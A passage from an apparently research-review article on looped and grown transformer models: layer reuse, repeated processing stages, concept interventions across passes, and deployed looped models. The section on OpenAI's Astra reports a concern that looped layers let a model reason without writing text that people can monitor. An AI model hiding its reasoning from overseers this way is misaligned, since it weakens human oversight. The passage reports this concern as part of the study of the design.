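The advantage of growing was less consistent in models with 360 million parameters and 32 layers. MIDAS scored 28.4% on the reasoning primitives and LIDAS 31.6%, compared with 30.0% for the ordinary model. When Kapl and colleagues repeated this comparison in their 2025 study with different random starting weights and a different order of training data, MIDAS reached 34.1% and LIDAS 37.1%, compared with 29.9% for the ordinary model. MIDAS's score therefore changed by about six points for reasons unrelated to the method. The larger models were each trained only once, so LIDAS's 13-point lead is encouraging, but the gap between the two growing methods is not reliable. After extra training on mathematical text, MIDAS was slightly ahead.

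Models can also score better on these tasks without copied layers. The 2025 study tested LayerNorm scaling, which divides the input to layer l by √l. The larger model with this scaling scored 44.4% on the reasoning primitives, higher than with MIDAS, although by the study's measures it relied less on late layers than the ordinary model did.

Running a block again gives stronger evidence of a link between growing and looping. Without further training, an extra pass through four middle layers as much as doubled the grown models' accuracy at continuing a sequence of real words, while the ordinary model rarely benefited. Most of the gain came from the first extra pass, and more than two extra passes often made results worse.

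Kapl and colleagues then included one extra pass through layers 8 to 11 in the final phase of training. Compared with the same training without the extra pass, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 10.6% to 12.6% in the ordinary model and from 13.3% to 17.4% in LIDAS. Ordinary layers can therefore learn to process their own output fairly quickly, but growing a model seems to make this easier. The researchers also tried the reverse, letting the shared weights of looped models diverge during fine-tuning on variable assignments. These models did worse than those whose weights stayed tied.

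### The stages of an ordinary model on every pass

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* that each pass of a looped model usually goes through its own sequence of stages. The passes don't usually form one long sequence in which the first pass does the work of early layers and the last pass does the work of late layers.

They tracked the stages partly by how widely attention spreads over the text. If a head at position i gives weight αᵢⱼ to each position j up to i, their mixing score for that position is

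−Σⱼ αᵢⱼ ln αᵢⱼ / ln i

The measure is 0 if all the weight falls on one token and 1 if every token gets equal weight. A layer's score is the average of this measure over positions after the first. In ordinary models, the score rises and falls at characteristic depths.

In Ouro 1.4B, which loops its entire stack, the profile of a single pass closely resembled that of an ordinary Llama model from bottom to top. A pass through Parcae, another looped model, resembled an ordinary model of the same design trained with only one pass. Neither looped model started from an ordinary model's weights, so the order of the stages seems to develop on its own during training.

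Models converted from ordinary ones behaved somewhat differently. In a converted Llama model, the unshared layers at the beginning and end kept the first and last stages, and the looped layers repeated only the middle ones. Huginn, a research model with four looped layers between two unshared layers at each end, was an exception. Its profile matched no ordinary model the researchers knew of. They attribute this to the way Huginn rescales the residual stream at every layer, which prevents the very large activations that seem to drive the usual stages.

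The repeated stages have a mathematical explanation in models whose states settle down. Suppose a loop consists of layers B₁ to Bₖ, and at some point a full pass leaves the state X unchanged:

Bₖ(…B₂(B₁(X))…) = X

Once the state X entering the first layer stops changing between passes, the state after that layer, B₁(X), stops changing too, and so does the state after each later layer. The layers' outputs can differ from one another, but the model cycles through the same outputs on every pass, and its attention patterns repeat as well. Blayney and colleagues ran four models for 128 passes and found that three approached such a cycle, while the states of the fourth, Ouro, continued to drift.

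Once the model settles into a cycle, a layer receives the same input each time and so produces the same output. This repetition is too trivial to count as functional reuse. The passes before the model settles are more informative, because the same weights then operate on different states.

Identical weights also don't guarantee identical behaviour when the state keeps drifting. In a small version of Parcae, the researchers used a single factor, ρ, to control how much of the old state each pass carried forward. They trained the models with up to 16 passes and tested them with up to 128. At ρ = 0.25, the stages hardly changed over the extra passes. At ρ = 1, the stages drifted away from those the model had learned, and its predictions got worse.

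### Identical weights, different work

Ouro's passes differ from one another even when it runs no more of them than it did in training. The first pass receives the input token vectors, while later passes receive a state from which one can already read a prediction. Blayney and colleagues found that in later passes, the early layers turn this state back into a form less suited to predicting the next token, and the later layers then rebuild a prediction. The first pass has no prediction to undo, so the same early layers have a different effect there.

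Wang and Reid used the Jacobian lens to examine such differences for individual concepts in the larger Ouro-2.6B. When the model was given a riddle about the currency of the boot-shaped country, the middle layers contained "boots", "footwear" and "shoe" on the first pass. "Italy" appeared in the same layers on the second pass and remained there for the next two. For an easier question about the capital of the Eiffel Tower's country, "Paris" was already the top word at the end of the first pass. When the model added 47 and 38, "eighty" appeared at the end of the second pass, but the full answer didn't settle in the middle layers until the fourth. The same weights thus identify a country on one pass and maintain it on another, depending on what the state contains.

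Wang and Reid's measurements of average effects support the same conclusion. In Huginn, they calculated the average Jacobian from each layer to the end of a nearby pass. The matrices for two passes had a cosine of 0.9991 when the distances matched, so a layer's average effect within its own pass is nearly the same on every pass. Ouro's passes were also similar, at 0.885. But when measured by its effect on the final output, an Ouro layer was no more similar to itself on another pass (0.676) than two layers were on average (0.711). A layer's contribution to the answer therefore depends on which pass it runs in, even though its weights are the same.

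The directions that represent a concept don't carry over directly between Ouro's passes, as the failed attempt to transfer "Italy" showed. This is because Ouro is trained to predict the next token at the end of every pass, so each pass turns its results into a prediction and the next pass has to turn that prediction back into concepts it can use.

Interventions suggest that later passes rebuild concepts rather than merely carrying them forward. When Wang and Reid replaced an intermediate concept on the second, third and fourth passes, Ouro gave the answer for the new concept in 38% of trials. When they replaced it on the second pass alone, Ouro did so in 21%. When this failed, the new answer typically ranked seventh at the end of the second pass but fell to 44th by the end of the fourth, while the original answer returned to first. Deleting the concept's direction on the second pass alone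 changed none of 42 correct answers.

This is close to the blocking test for functional reuse, in which a later part of the model restores a result that the researcher has removed. But the later passes may recover the concept from related information left in the state, without repeating the full lookup. When Wang and Reid deleted the ten concept directions that best described the state on the second pass, only six of the 42 answers survived, although deleting ten random directions usually did little harm. The later passes can evidently restore a small amount of missing information, but they can't easily start again from the prompt.

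Huginn can appear to keep an answer from one pass to the next when it is recomputing it each time. After the prompt "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", "Tokyo" became readable by the second or third pass and stayed readable through all 16. Huginn also receives an encoding of the prompt at the start of every pass. When the researchers cut off this input from the eighth pass onwards, the median rank of the right answer worsened from 11 to 2,749 within one pass, and then to about 40,000, no better than chance.

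Removing an input that the layers always receive in training could disrupt them for other reasons, so Wang and Reid also replaced it partway through with the encoding of a different prompt. Huginn switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 trials, even when the replacement came as late as the twelfth pass. Together, the two experiments make continuous recomputation the better explanation, although the new input might overwrite an answer that would otherwise have persisted.

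### Learned access to every earlier layer

Looping gives a model the opportunity to repeat an operation. Another design gives later layers direct access to earlier results, which could reduce the need for repetition. *You Do Not Fully Utilize Transformer's Representation Capacity* (2025) introduced layer-integrated memory, or LIMe, in which an attention head can use keys and values from every layer up to its own. In simplified form, a head at layer l uses the keys

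r₀K₀ + r₁K₁ + … + rₗKₗ

where Kⱼ holds the keys from layer j and training sets the proportions r separately for each head. It combines the values in the same way.

The trained models drew on both nearby and distant layers. If only recent results mattered, the proportions would have concentrated on the layers just below. This shows that results computed many layers earlier remain useful when a model can read them separately from everything added to the residual stream since. It is evidence of long-range communication rather than repeated computation, because a head that reads a stored key doesn't perform the early layer's operation again. The third layer in each block of a grown model seems to do something similar through the ordinary residual stream, since it depends directly on nearly all the layers below it.

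### Looping in deployed models

At least one developer has documented a looped model trained at large scale. Raschka describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, which was trained on 28 trillion tokens and runs a stack of 22 layers twice. This gives it the effective depth of a 44-layer model in which each of the first 22 layers shares its weights with the layer 22 steps later.

Much less is public about OpenAI's Astra. In September 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that part of the model uses looped layers. The report attracted attention because a looped model can do more reasoning without writing it out as text that people can monitor. OpenAI researchers responded that the company had limited its use of the technique (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, promised more details later. After the model's release,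 Raschka (2026) still called the claims about its design "architecture rumors" in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*.

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Pachocki as saying that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". That limits the total number of sequential steps but doesn't show which layers repeat, or how often. The post's estimate of three to four passes is a guess based on this statement. Even a confirmed number would be little evidence about whether separate layers reuse the same computations, because looped layers share their weights by design.

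### What carries over to ordinary models

Kapl and colleagues' ordinary models are the best evidence of what training does when nothing encourages a model to repeat computation. They had the same architecture and training data as the grown models, but showed no regular cycle, tolerated block swaps less well and rarely benefited from an extra pass. Ordinary training doesn't seem to arrange the layers into repeated blocks, at least in models of up to 1.7 billion parameters.

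It could still produce less regular copies. A lookup that occurs only at layers 5 and 20 would not create a cycle, and a comparison of whole MLPs could miss it. Much larger models may also differ. Ng's Qwen2-72B, for example, could use a second pass through seven of its layers without being trained to do so.

Another reason looped models are an imperfect analogy is that one pass in Ouro or Parcae resembles a whole ordinary model. Their layers repeat only after a full sequence of stages, which an ordinary model goes through just once. Layers 5 and 20 of an ordinary model correspond more closely to two different layers within a pass, which usually do different things, than to the same layer on two passes.

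In the grown models, single layers within a block have different roles, and only the block as a whole repeats. Of the findings on these models, this is the most likely to apply to ordinary models. Comparing single layers can miss this pattern if it pairs layers from different positions in two blocks. Researchers looking for reuse in ordinary models should therefore also compare short runs of layers, keeping the order within each run.

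Experiments that grow a model by inserting copies of its layers also show that a copy can survive tens of thousands of steps of separate training. They can't show that training would create the repetition, because the researchers supplied it. A useful variation would insert a block with random weights instead and test whether its layers came to resemble the layers four positions away. If they did, training would have created the repetition.
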